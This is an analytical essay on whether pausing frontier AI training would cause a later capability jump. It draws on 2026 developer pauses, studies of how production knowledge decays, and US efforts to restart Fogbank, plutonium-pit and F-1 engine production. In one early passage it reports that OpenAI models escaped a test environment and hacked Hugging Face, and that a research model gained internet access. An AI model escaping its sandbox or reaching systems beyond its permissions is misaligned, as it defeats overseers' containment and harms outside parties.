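| Cap on the largest training runs | Smaller runs, research, chipmaking, sale of existing models | Better chips and algorithms | Practice in running very large training jobs |
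| Halt to all capability research | Chipmaking, sale of existing models | Better chips | Research teams and their unwritten methods |
| Halt to advanced chip production | Research and training on existing chips | Better algorithms | Chip factories' workers, suppliers and know-how |

Most of the overhang debate concerns a cap on the largest training runs, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called for a pause in all AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. He thought it would take many years to make the risk very small.

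Developers' self-imposed pauses in 2026 were far shorter and narrower. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, then stayed on hold while smaller runs continued. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on October 1.

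Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to offset part of the delay, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

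Amodei called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable," as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and did not present the delay as a step toward one. The delay is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company released two updated models on November 9.

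These pauses ended, or were due to end, before a new generation of chips could arrive or many researchers could move to other fields, so they are poor tests of either overhang or erosion. The engineers Anthropic reassigned still work there and could return to their old projects.

### Looking for overhang in other technologies

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger searched two collections of data for precedents and published the results in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and output, and the Discontinuous Progress Investigation has 21 case studies, most of which track record performance. Heninger went through several hundred graphs looking for a clear trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend, and he found no good example of overhang. He counted a case only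 if something external, such as a war or a law, had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the recovery.

The land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War redirected industry, and did not resume in earnest until 1963, when a jet-powered car first took the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. The record rose very quickly for two years after 1963, but it did not quite return to its earlier trend, and then paused again. Heninger suggested that people would have tried jet engines sooner, and progress would have been smoother, if land speed records had mattered more.

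Optical cable looked much more like an overhang on a graph, because its capacity rose steadily, stalled, and then caught up with the old trend. Heninger excluded it because the pause had a technical cause. The fourth generation of cable required three changes at once, while most generations had required only one. We can learn little from such a stall about what happens when a government stops a technology that could have kept advancing.

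He also considered Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. He could not find comparable production costs from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

Heninger gave several reasons why overhang might be rare. Bans tend to last because the coalition that won them still exists when the ban is due to end, while the industry has lost money and influence. When a ban does end, some restrictions often remain. For example, scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) in 1974 and replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later. Heninger wrote in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that most of the historical evidence came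 from pauses of about 50 years.

A ban can also destroy the enthusiasm that new technologies depend on. Investors might return quickly, but students would have chosen other subjects and experienced people would have moved to other careers. A technology's inputs may also improve more slowly during a pause. AI developers are major buyers of graphics chips and the only market for TPUs, Google's specialized AI chips, so a pause could weaken the incentive to improve both. Heninger concluded that AI progress would be more likely to resume at its old rate or a slower one than to jump.

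### How much the search can show

Heninger's search is less powerful than the number of graphs suggests. Most technologies never undergo an externally imposed pause, so most of the graphs could not have shown an overhang. The search's power depends on how many of the technologies had such a pause while their inputs kept improving, and Heninger did not give that number. If overhang follows 30% of such pauses, someone who examined five would have a 17% chance of finding no case, and someone who examined ten would have a 3% chance.

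Searching for a full return to the trend also makes partial recoveries easy to miss. A technology that recovered half its lost ground in a year would not fit the pattern, but it would still alarm anyone worried about sudden progress. The land speed record is a partial case. Fast cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so the engines could improve without them. This supports Heninger's point about inputs and suggests that AI could develop an overhang if chips had enough other buyers.

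A pause that never ends produces no jump, but the argument that bans last does not address what would happen if a pause did end. Heninger's own notes also mention a study of closely decided state referendums, which found that about 40% of the policies were still in effect after a few decades. More than half had therefore ended, though probably few of the policies resembled a ban on a technology.

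Heninger also pointed to nuclear power. Advocates of lighter regulation hope that reactors could become ten times cheaper, but extending the cost trend of the mid-1960s to the present would make them a million times cheaper. This comparison is weak because overhang does not require an early trend to continue forever, and the cost of steel and concrete alone would prevent a millionfold drop. Nuclear power also provides no evidence of what happens when a restriction ends, because the regulations remain in place.

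A reader of the AI Impacts article suggested that AI might differ from the technologies in the search, because most of those advance mainly through research on the technology itself, which a pause would stop. If AI advances mainly through cheaper computing, much of what it needs would keep improving during a pause.

### Whether the inputs would keep improving

Skeptics of the overhang argument doubt that chips would improve at the old rate without AI developers racing to buy them. They expect that during a pause, companies would spend less on chip research, new factories, data centers and AI research, and fewer people would enter the field. A sudden jump in AI capability after a pause would be more plausible if the pause held back only one input while everything else advanced. If it held back all of them, developers would face one bottleneck after another once it ended. Some work also has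 to happen in order, such as building a factory before making chips in it, and more money can speed this up only so much.

Defenders reply that companies need AI chips for inference, or running trained models for users, as well as for training. Demand for inference could keep growing as customers found new uses for existing models. Robots and video games need chips too. Factories and research programs already under way would probably continue for a few years, and students might not turn away from AI unless they expected a long, worldwide pause.

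The two sides explain the 2023 chip shortage differently. The skeptics thought chipmakers had been cautious about expanding during a boom and would be even more cautious in a pause. Their opponents blamed the time it takes to build factories and the market power of Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, which could earn more by limiting supply. If so, a pause might give supply time to catch up. The shortage fits both explanations, so it cannot settle the argument.

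The reply about inference is persuasive for a cap on the largest training runs, because developers could keep selling and improving smaller models. It is less persuasive for a halt to all capability research. Existing models would still have users, but demand might level off if the models stopped improving. The reply fails for a halt to advanced chip production, because demand would remain but factories could not meet it.

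### Checking an estimate of a 32,000-fold jump

One opponent of a pause estimated that after three years developers could train a model with the equivalent of about 32,000 times as much computation as before. The figure is the product of a 64-fold gain from better chips, a 64-fold gain from better algorithms and an 8-fold gain from bigger budgets.

The factor of 64 for chips assumes three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards, each four times as good as the last. But Nvidia released the RTX 3090 in 2020, the 4090 in 2022 and the 5090 in 2025. At that pace, three more generations would take about six and a half years. The fourfold improvement also refers to inference rather than training. A doubling every 2.5 years gives a factor of only 2.3 over three years. Specialized AI chips may improve faster, but reaching 64 in that time would require a doubling every six months.

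The factor for algorithms is the figure for chips reused, not a separate measurement, and it rests on the claim that algorithms have improved faster than hardware. If algorithms improved only as fast as chips on the slower trend, this factor would also be 2.3. It could well be higher, but a cap on large runs would probably limit it. Zach Stein-Perlman notes in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* that some improvements in algorithms become possible or worthwhile only at larger scale.

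The budget factor assumes that the amount developers are willing to spend on a single training run doubles every year. That is slower than past growth, which was threefold a year according to the estimate, and developers could switch data centers from inference to training as soon as the cap ended. But investors would have to keep raising their commitments for three years without seeing a larger model.

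| Factor over three years | Original estimate | Slower chips, algorithms to match | Slower chips, fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 64 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Algorithms | 64 | 2.3 | 64 |
| Budgets | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Product | 32,768 | 42 | about 1,200 |

If budgets stayed flat, the last two products would fall to about 5 and 150. Any figure from 5 to 1,200 is defensible on these assumptions, and the upper part of that range would still be a very large increase for a single step.

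The estimate also compares the first run after the pause with the last run before it. Without a pause, developers would have had chips that were at least as good and algorithms that were probably better, so they might have made the same progress in the same three years. Most of the 32,000 is therefore progress that the pause would postpone. Any danger would come from how quickly that progress arrived afterward.

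### Where the two sides part

Stein-Perlman describes two simple models of what happens when a developer resumes large training runs. In one, it catches up with where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it resumes at its old rate and stays behind by the length of the pause. He expects the truth to lie somewhere between them. If a pause lasts T years and developers recover a share k of the lost progress over the next s years, their speed during the recovery, as a multiple of the normal rate, is:

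1 + k × T / s

Making up all the progress lost in a three-year pause within one year would require four times the normal rate of progress. Making up half of it over three years would require only 1.5 times the normal rate, an increase society might hardly notice. Anthropic expects smaller-scale research to make up for part of its delay. If it is right, k is between 0 and 1.

How much developers can recover after a pause depends partly on their experience with smaller training runs. Stein-Perlman asks how much better a run of 10^28 operations would go if the developer had completed a 10^27 run a year earlier. If this practice matters a great deal, extra chips can't fully replace it, and developers would have to work up through the intermediate sizes after a pause. If it matters little, a developer with enough chips could go straight to the largest run.

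The recovery also depends on how the pause ends. A cap might end suddenly because a court struck it down, the law expired or a rival country seemed to be pulling ahead. Lawmakers could instead raise the cap in steps, which would spread out the recovery, but they would have to write the steps into the law and resist pressure to skip them. Cheaper chips would also make the cap harder to enforce over time, because more organizations could afford a forbidden training run.

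Better models also speed up further progress by bringing in revenue, attracting researchers and helping with the research, so Stein-Perlman thinks full recovery is less realistic than the simple catch-up model implies. The effect may already be large. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). A pause would delay better research tools, but under a cap on training alone, researchers could keep using existing tools to improve algorithms, which would add to the overhang.

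The remaining disagreement is about how much harm a rapid advance after a pause would do. Opponents of a pause think safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, so they would learn less without new ones to study. Supporters answer that a pause gains time if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during it. Someone who expects such AI within three years therefore has more to gain from a three-year pause than someone who expects it in twenty, even if both predict the same jump in capability when the pause ends.

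## How fast production knowledge decays

How much an industry loses in a pause depends largely on how quickly its experience fades. Economists have estimated this rate from the records of shipyards, factories and ambulance companies. Their estimates range from losing a quarter of the stock of experience every month to no loss.

### Measuring the loss

Economists infer the stock of experience from a factory's monthly output and the labor that went into each unit. They assume that it grows and shrinks as in the small model of a stall, but month by month:

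E(t+1) = (1 − d) × E(t) + q(t)

They also assume that L, the labor a unit needs, follows a learning curve based on that stock:

ln L(t) = ln A − b × ln E(t) + error

The depreciation rate d and the output q are now monthly, and A is the labor a unit takes when experience is 1. An economist picks a trial value of d, computes E from the output record, and checks how well the second equation fits the actual hours. The estimate is the value of d that fits best. If d is zero, E is cumulative output and the equation is the classic learning curve.

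Estimating forgetting from production records requires output that rises and falls. Military contractors usually build at a steady pace, and Benkard points out in *Learning and Forgetting* that records from such a program might fit two explanations equally well: a 20% learning rate without forgetting, or a 25% rate with 5% forgetting. Under steady production, forgetting makes the learning curve level off because new experience only replaces what fades. But the curve would also level off if the factory had run out of improvements to make.

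Even when output is uneven, lower costs can themselves raise output. Benkard dealt with this problem by relying on changes in output that he could link to outside conditions, such as oil prices and the size of the world economy. These conditions affected airlines' demand for aircraft but were beyond the manufacturer's control.

### Two estimates for the same shipyards

The highest well-known estimate comes from Argote, Beckman and Epple's 1990 study of the wartime yards that built Liberty ships. They found that a yard lost about 25% of its experience each month. At that rate, only 3% would remain after a year without output, and a working yard's skill would come almost entirely from its past few months of work.

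López and Suñé report in *Turnover-induced Forgetting* that Argote and colleagues found no significant effect of hiring and firing on productivity. This is surprising, since one would expect a loss that fast to have something to do with workers leaving. López and Suñé suspect that studies of this kind miss the effect because their observations are so far apart that a drop in productivity can come and go between them.

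Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the yards using new data he assembled from original records in the National Archives. He found much slower forgetting than earlier researchers had reported, and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero".

The richer records let Thompson account for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that starts on an unfamiliar type of ship needs more labor per ship, even if it has forgotten nothing about the old type. An economist who treated all ships alike would mistake that extra labor for forgetting. Thompson also tried other forms of the learning curve. The usual formula predicts endless improvement, so progress that merely levels off can look like forgetting.

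Both studies cover the same industry in the same war, so their results must differ because of data and method. Thompson's data are better, and the 25% figure is a poor basis for predicting the effects of a halt. But the yards he studied were launching one ship after another. Even if they lost no know-how during that time, a closed yard might still lose a great deal.

### The Lockheed TriStar

Benkard studied an aircraft whose output varied far more, Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar. Lockheed built 250 of these airliners between 1970 and 1984, with annual output ranging from 4 to 42. The market was volatile, and the TriStar competed with a very similar plane, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. Lockheed gave Benkard the direct labor hours for nearly every TriStar.

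The early planes followed a normal learning curve. By the 112th, in the fifth year of production, labor per plane had fallen to 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first plane took. Then it began to rise. Demand for air travel had slumped and Lockheed had slowed production, but the hours kept rising after output recovered. They reached a second peak at the 181st plane, which Lockheed finished in March 1980.

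Benkard considered several explanations other than lost experience. If Lockheed had been keeping idle workers on its payroll, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high again. A strike in late 1977 came when the line was already slow, and it had little effect on the schedule. Allowing experience to depreciate reduced the variation that Benkard's equation left unexplained by roughly three-quarters. He estimated that Lockheed lost 4–5% of its experience a month. At 4%, 61% of it would remain after a year.

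Part of the rise in labor came from a new variant, the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage and fewer doors. Benkard estimated that building one version gave Lockheed only about 70% as much useful experience for building the other. The first -500 therefore needed about 25% more labor than another plane of the older type would have. Allowing for this lowered his estimate of the monthly loss from 4.8% to 4.0%, a much smaller reduction than Thompson's correction produced.

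Lockheed may have been unusually prone to losing production knowledge on the TriStar. Under its union contract, senior workers could move into vacancies and, during layoffs, take the jobs of junior colleagues. One opening could set off as many as ten moves, and many of the workers who moved needed retraining. Benkard noted that economists had so far documented such forgetting only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, which all rely heavily on labor and have high turnover.

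The economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski think Benkard overestimated forgetting even for the TriStar. Clement reports that their model of aircraft production included strikes, parts shortages and planes grounded for maintenance. Grounded planes can affect production because airlines sometimes ask a manufacturer to take replacement parts from unfinished aircraft. The model closely matched the costs of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, including a rise in cost as output increased, without assuming any organizational forgetting. It gave forgetting a much smaller role for the TriStar, but the economists had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and had to use a substitute measure.

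Their criticism lowers the estimate of how much Lockheed itself forgot. It has less bearing on the total damage from a slump, since parts may run short in a recovery because suppliers shrank when orders fell. Someone deciding whether to order the next plane would pay for the delay whether it came from lost know-how or missing parts.

### Workers who leave and skills that fade

A company can lose experience because workers leave or because those who stay get rusty. Factory totals cannot separate the two causes. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) separates them by following individual paramedics through records of ambulance runs for injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005.

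Their method gives separate retention rates to people who stay and people who leave. Let λ be the share of past experience that a worker who stays retains from one period to the next, and γ the share of a departed worker's experience that the company still benefits from. If newcomers learn as usefully as veterans do, turnover accounts for this share of the forgetting:

(λ − γ) / (1 − γ)

Suppose workers who stay retain 95% of their experience and the company keeps 85% of the experience of those who leave. Turnover then accounts for two-thirds of the loss and skill decay for one-third. David and Brachet found roughly this split in their data.

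If the same split held in a halted industry, keeping staff on the payroll would prevent most of the loss. But the paramedics were still working, whereas idle engineers would get no practice, so fading skill would probably matter more in a halt. Ambulance companies are also unusual in having to send the nearest crew. They cannot give the hardest jobs to their best people, as a factory manager might when experienced workers are scarce.

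Bailey's *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (1989) reports a laboratory experiment on how individuals lose skill. Paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then repeated the task up to 114 days later. How much they forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away, but not on how quickly they had learned. People forget tasks with a set sequence of steps much more easily than tasks of continuous control, such as riding a bicycle. Much factory work follows a set sequence and is therefore easy to forget, although workers with years of practice may retain more than volunteers with a few hours.

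Hiring can also reduce average experience even when nobody leaves or forgets. López and Suñé followed a Spanish company's salted-cod cutting line for 225 shifts. The line normally had about three permanent workers but grew to between six and ten at busy times, partly with temporary staff. New workers were cautious around the high-speed saws, and productivity fell as they lowered the team's average experience. An industry that restarts by hiring faces this problem on a much larger scale. However, the study covers only one simple job and has no data on individual workers' output.

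A high estimated depreciation rate can be weak evidence of forgetting, as Levitt and colleagues' study of a car plant shows. They estimated that the plant lost 3–7% of its experience each week, or roughly 14–28% a month, which is close to the old estimate for the Liberty yards. Yet a new shift of inexperienced workers at the plant made fewer defects than the original shift almost from the start. Adding forgetting to the equation also barely improved its fit. Defects were most common on Mondays, which would fit workers forgetting a little over the weekend, but Levitt and colleagues thought other causes probably contributed.

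### Three years without output

If a producer makes nothing for 36 months, it keeps a fraction (1 − d)^36 of its experience, and its unit cost rises by a factor of (1 − d)^(−36b). The table assumes a learning rate of 20% and a unit cost that rises in proportion to labor.

| Monthly loss | Basis | Experience left | Unit cost compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Argote and colleagues, Liberty ships | 0.003% | 28 times |
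| 5% | Benkard, ignoring the new variant | 16% | 1.8 times |
| 4% | Benkard, allowing for the new variant | 23% | 1.6 times |
| 0% | Thompson, lowest plausible rate | 100% | No change |

The factor of 28 is not believable, because even starting from scratch takes far less labor than that. Lockheed's first TriStar took only about six times as much labor as its most efficient one. A 25% monthly loss takes the formula far outside the range of experience in which anyone has tested it.

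Even the modest figures are less certain than they look, because they combine a forgetting rate from one study with a learning rate from elsewhere. Benkard's estimates of the two rates should be used together. He found that doubling Lockheed's experience cut labor per plane by about 36%, much more than the usual 20%. At that learning rate, losing 4% of experience a month raises the labor per plane to 2.5 times its old level after three years.

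The assumed rate of knowledge loss also changes how long a halt must last before it prolongs itself. If buyers will pay up to 30% more than the old cost and the learning rate is 20%, the small model of a stall puts this threshold at less than three months when 25% of knowledge is lost each month, and at about 20 months when 4% is lost each month.

None of these producers stopped for three years. Lockheed never built fewer than four TriStars in a year, and the other studies also followed organizations that were still working. The equation assumes that the same fraction of experience disappears every month, whether the line is slow or shut. In a real shutdown, the loss might be slow while the core team stayed together, sudden when it broke up, and slower again once only drawings and finished examples were left. For gaps of decades, the histories of weapons and space programs are better evidence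 than any monthly rate.

Companies also have some control over how fast they lose production knowledge. Benkard suggests that a company might gain by avoiding layoffs during a slump, even without enough work for everyone, or by arranging to rehire the same people later. A halt that managers expect and prepare for could therefore do less damage than a sudden slump of the same length.

### How fast skill comes back

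The equation for experience also predicts the speed of recovery. If a producer returns at once to its old rate of output, the gap between its current and former experience shrinks by a fraction d each month. After the three-year halt, a producer that loses 4% of its experience a month would need about 27 months to bring its cost within 10% of the old level, while one that loses 25% a month would need five.

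A producer that forgets quickly also relearns quickly, because its stock of experience is small. If a steady producer loses 25% of its experience each month, its stock equals only four months of output, compared with 25 months at a 4% loss. Very rapid forgetting would therefore make the first units after a halt expensive but do little lasting harm, provided somebody bought those units.

A partial recovery in orders may not be enough to stop the loss of experience. At a forgetting rate of 4% a month, a producer with experience equivalent to 60 planes loses 2.4 planes' worth each month, so it must build about 29 a year to stay level. This helps explain why the labor hours per plane for the TriStar -500 rose for about two years after its introduction, even as Lockheed raised production.

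Direct evidence on relearning comes mostly from new tasks and short breaks, such as the aircraft makers' strikes. At the car plant, the second model reached the first model's defect rate within four weeks, but a specialized third model still had about twice as many defects as the others over the last 12 weeks of the production year. López and Suñé assumed that a worker on the cod line had little left to learn after 100 shifts, or about five months of ordinary work weeks. In all these cases, beginners could learn beside people who already knew the job, so a restart after a complete halt would probably take longer.

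Building quickly after a restart should help. Benkard used his estimates to calculate how much labor Lockheed would have needed to make a single version of the TriStar at a steady pace. Building 40 planes a year instead of 20, and so finishing in half the time, would have cut average labor per plane by 13%, because less experience would have faded between planes.

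## Relearning lost processes in US weapons and space programs

The estimates of how fast experience fades all come from producers that kept working. American weapons and rocket programs have tried to remake products that nobody had made for 15 years or more, which is closer to a full halt. These programs left no monthly labor records like those economists need, but they show what was missing when people tried again and how they dealt with it.

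### Losing and recovering Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s and kept few records of the process. In the early 1990s, when no program needed more of it, the government decided to end production and dismantle the factory, leaving only a pilot plant for small test batches. Almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank then retired or left.

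The weapons laboratories anticipated this kind of problem. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that scientists were recording the country's bomb-making know-how in an archive called the Knowledge Preservation Project. Scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico warned that without it, the country might be unable to maintain its weapons or restart production in 10 or 20 years.

In 2000 the government began refurbishing the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and needed Fogbank again. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the warheads, ran the program. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, later investigated what went wrong. According to its report, *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), NNSA recognized from the start that Fogbank was among the program's highest risks.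 The agency planned to build a new factory early, practice at the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop an alternative material in case both failed.

NNSA carried out little of this as intended. The new factory was supposed to open in March 2005, which would have left two years to relearn the process, but it opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003 because NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and resumed only in 2004. NNSA dropped the alternative material almost immediately, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In its own review of the earlier W87 warhead refurbishment, NNSA had warned against assuming that a past success could simply be repeated.

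In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It made the material a priority for its laboratories and factories, in an effort called Code Blue, but could not solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008, and the Navy had to replace aging parts in its old warheads while it waited.

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Fixing Fogbank production cost $22 million, and reviving the effort to develop the alternative material cost $23 million. The other $24 million kept the Pantex assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included maintaining technicians' skills while they had no warheads to assemble. The total was about 2% of the program's cost, estimated at $3.1 billion in 2009, but this percentage is only a rough guide because NNSA often changed how it estimated costs.

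NNSA was producing usable Fogbank by spring 2008 and finished the last refurbished W76 in December 2018. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2020) says the process had been dormant for about 25 years, but only about 15 years passed between the early 1990s and the opening of the new factory.

### An impurity that turned out to matter

Los Alamos explained the failed batches in a 2009 article in its weapons journal. According to a summary in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the new team had reconstructed the process from historical records because most of the original staff were no longer available. The reconstructed process produced a purer material, but the warhead depended on an impurity in the original, so NNSA had to revise the process to put it back.

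The first makers of Fogbank probably didn't know that the impurity mattered, since the new team would presumably have kept it if the old records had marked it as essential. In that case, the impurity's importance wasn't even tacit knowledge, and neither veterans nor archives could have passed it on. The old factory had made good Fogbank because it kept using the same materials and steps, and the new one changed something that nobody knew was important.

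The damage came from changing the process after the people best able to investigate the change had left, so a steady depreciation rate describes this kind of loss badly. If the old factory had reopened unchanged after a few years, the impurity would probably still have been there. If NNSA had moved production to a new factory without a halt, the impurity might have disappeared anyway, although experienced staff with good samples at hand would probably have found the cause sooner.

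NNSA may now understand Fogbank better than the original makers did, because it knows about one condition they met by accident. NNSA called the new material "as good as, if not better than, the original product."

### Lost knowledge or poor planning

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for arms reductions, disputed in *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) that a lost workforce was mainly to blame. It thought GAO's report suggested that bad planning and incompetent management at NNSA had contributed at least as much. GAO's chronology gives this reading good support, since the new factory and the first warhead were both about a year late.

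The factory was late because its schedule had no margin for delay, and because NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. NNSA imposed stricter rules late in the project, and the contractor then had to add equipment built to withstand earthquakes and bad weather. The manager of the W76 program could not settle the dispute because he had no authority over construction. These are mostly failures of management, but lost experience may also have contributed. The factory was the first new manufacturing building at Y-12 in 30 years, and GAO thought the lack of recent construction experience had made problems more likely.

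In answers to common questions, reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA said that it never lost the recipe and faced only the usual difficulties of starting a complex new process. It also acknowledged that the departure of experienced staff made the job harder. GAO, however, said that NNSA had lost the knowledge. Both accounts can be true if "recipe" means a written list of steps, since NNSA had enough records to reconstruct the process but did not at first know everything that made it work.

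Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* goes further than the Center and concludes from the Los Alamos article that Fogbank only needed more emphasis. But Code Blue gave it a great deal of emphasis, and the first attempt still failed. Nuclear Watch also recalls that supporters of new warhead designs had cited the trouble with Fogbank as evidence that the country could not keep refurbishing old warheads. Opponents therefore had a political reason to play down the loss.

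Better planning would probably have prevented most of the delay, because NNSA would have found the bad batches with time to spare. NNSA would still have had to relearn the process, and it had set aside two years for that because it knew the experienced people were gone.

Other refurbishments suggest that NNSA often set unrealistic schedules. Problems with the W87 refurbishment added more than $300 million and about two years, and GAO blamed them largely on weak management and unclear leadership. In 2020, GAO found that NNSA had chosen a delivery date for the W80-4, a newer warhead program, more than a year earlier than its own risk analysis projected. However, both programs also involved restarting dormant production, so they can't show how NNSA would have managed without a gap.

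### Plutonium pits

A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear warhead. Rocky Flats, a plant in Colorado, made pits for US warheads until 1989, when production stopped after a federal raid over environmental violations. The country has not had a large pit factory since. Congress set the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) a target of making 80 pits a year in 2030, and NNSA planned to make 30 of them at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Los Alamos made about 30 pits for the W88 warhead between 2007 and the early 2010s, and in October 2024 it completed the first approved pit for a newer warhead, the W87-1.

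Savannah River is much further behind. NNSA approved the main building's cost and schedule and authorized full construction on October 15, 2026, according to Defense Daily's *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility*. The approved cost is $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). With full construction authorized so late, the plant has almost no chance of making 50 pits a year by 2030.

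The pits made at Los Alamos show that the country still has the skill, or has recovered it, at least on a small scale, but it doesn't have enough trained people to run a factory. NNSA is building a separate training center at Savannah River, where workers will practice with stand-in materials on the same kinds of equipment that the factory will use. Savannah River Nuclear Solutions' *NNSA announces approval to begin full construction of SRS specialized training facility* (2026) dates the approval to March 2026, and Defense Daily's *Early Equipment Delivery Advances Savannah River Pit Production Training Facility* reports that the first equipment arrived that September. The center could partly make up for the lack of a running factory by letting beginners make mistakes before the factory opens. They will still have to learn how plutonium behaves from the few people who work with it.

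Replacing the missing buildings seems to be the larger expense. Savannah River Site's *SRS opening new construction work fronts to accelerate SRPPF project* (2025) reports that the project includes more than 20 support facilities besides the main building. Not all of this expense is due to the halt, because Rocky Flats would have needed expensive repairs or replacement by now even if it had kept working, and any plutonium factory has to meet modern safety and environmental rules.

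Some of the cost may also come from starting with an unfinished design, as at Vogtle. Bureaucracy Times' *The Design Standard NNSA Lowered to Keep Its Plutonium Factory on Schedule* (2026) reports that NNSA waived its rule that a design should be 90% mature before the agency fixes a cost. It gives an early estimate for the plant of $6.9–11.1 billion, less than half the figure NNSA has now approved. Bureaucracy Times is an anonymous blog, so these details need confirmation from a better source.

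The long gap in pit production may be due as much to weak demand as to lost capability. Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argue in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that NNSA is cutting corners on safety and bypassing financial oversight to fix a problem that leading scientists say does not exist. If they are right, the country could have kept using its old pits, and the gap lasted partly because the government had no pressing reason to end it.

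### The Saturn V's main engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The last Saturn V flew in 1973. The manufacturer, Rocketdyne, preserved the F-1's documentation and also recorded interviews with the people who had designed and built it. According to Day's *A mighty thunderous silence*, the interviewers asked which parts had been difficult to make and what tricks the builders had learned. Engineers could also take apart complete engines that NASA had in storage and in museums.

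The interviews mattered because skilled welders had joined many of the parts by hand, so the drawings could not fully describe a finished engine. Even the interviews probably missed some of the small adjustments by individual welders and machinists, since people do not always notice or remember making them.

In 1992 Rocketdyne studied what it would take to build an improved version of the F-1 engine, the F-1A. It found 248 employees with F-1 experience still at the company and another 76 who had retired but could help. It estimated that restarting production would cost $315 million, or 18% of the original engine's $1.77 billion development cost in the same dollars. The estimate apparently left out the work needed on the old test stands, and Rocketdyne had an interest in making a restart look affordable. But the company had restarted an engine line before, when it put engines for the Delta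 rocket back into production in 1989 after a gap of 21 years. It had kept making other engines in the meantime, so it had never lost its whole workforce.

The price of each F-1A depended heavily on the size of the order. Rocketdyne expected to build an engine for $15 million if NASA ordered at least 40. Spreading the restart cost over N engines gives an average, in millions of dollars, of:

15 + 315 / N

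For 40 engines, this is about $23 million each. For ten, it would be at least $46 million each, since small batches also cost more per engine to build. NASA ordered none because the exploration program that might have used the F-1 had lost political support. Nothing in the study suggests that restarting production had become impossible or prohibitively expensive.

Twenty years later, most of those 324 veterans had probably stopped working. NASA had younger engineers take apart old F-1s as training, and in January 2013 it fired a gas generator, the part that drives the engine's pumps. Space.com's *Blast from the Past* reports that the team took one generator from an engine in storage and another from the Smithsonian's air and space museum. The old engines thus gave engineers a record they could measure and run, which included details nobody had written down.

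Meanwhile, Dynetics was working with Rocketdyne on a new version, the F-1B, under a $73.3 million NASA contract to study a larger booster. The engineers kept the proven basic design and nearly all the thrust of the F-1A but changed how the engine was made. They cut one major section from 5,600 parts to 40, mainly by casting large pieces instead of welding small ones together. They also planned to drop two of the most expensive components and replace the mechanical starting sequence with computer control. The F-1B would not have needed hand welding, so building it would not have depended on anyone still having that skill. NASA then ended the studies, and nobody has built a complete F-1B to test the expected savings.

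### Copying the old process or finding a new one

A lost process can be recovered exactly, by repeating it closely enough to get the same product, or replaced by a redesign that meets the same need another way. NNSA recovered Fogbank, while the F-1B team redesigned the engine. A major reason was the difference in what they could test. The United States ended underground nuclear testing in 1992, so NNSA could not explode a warhead with a substitute in it, and the Navy preferred Fogbank because the original had been proven in nuclear tests. Engineers can run a rocket engine on a test stand as often as the budget allows, and Rocketdyne had carried out 2,771 single-engine firings of the F-1.

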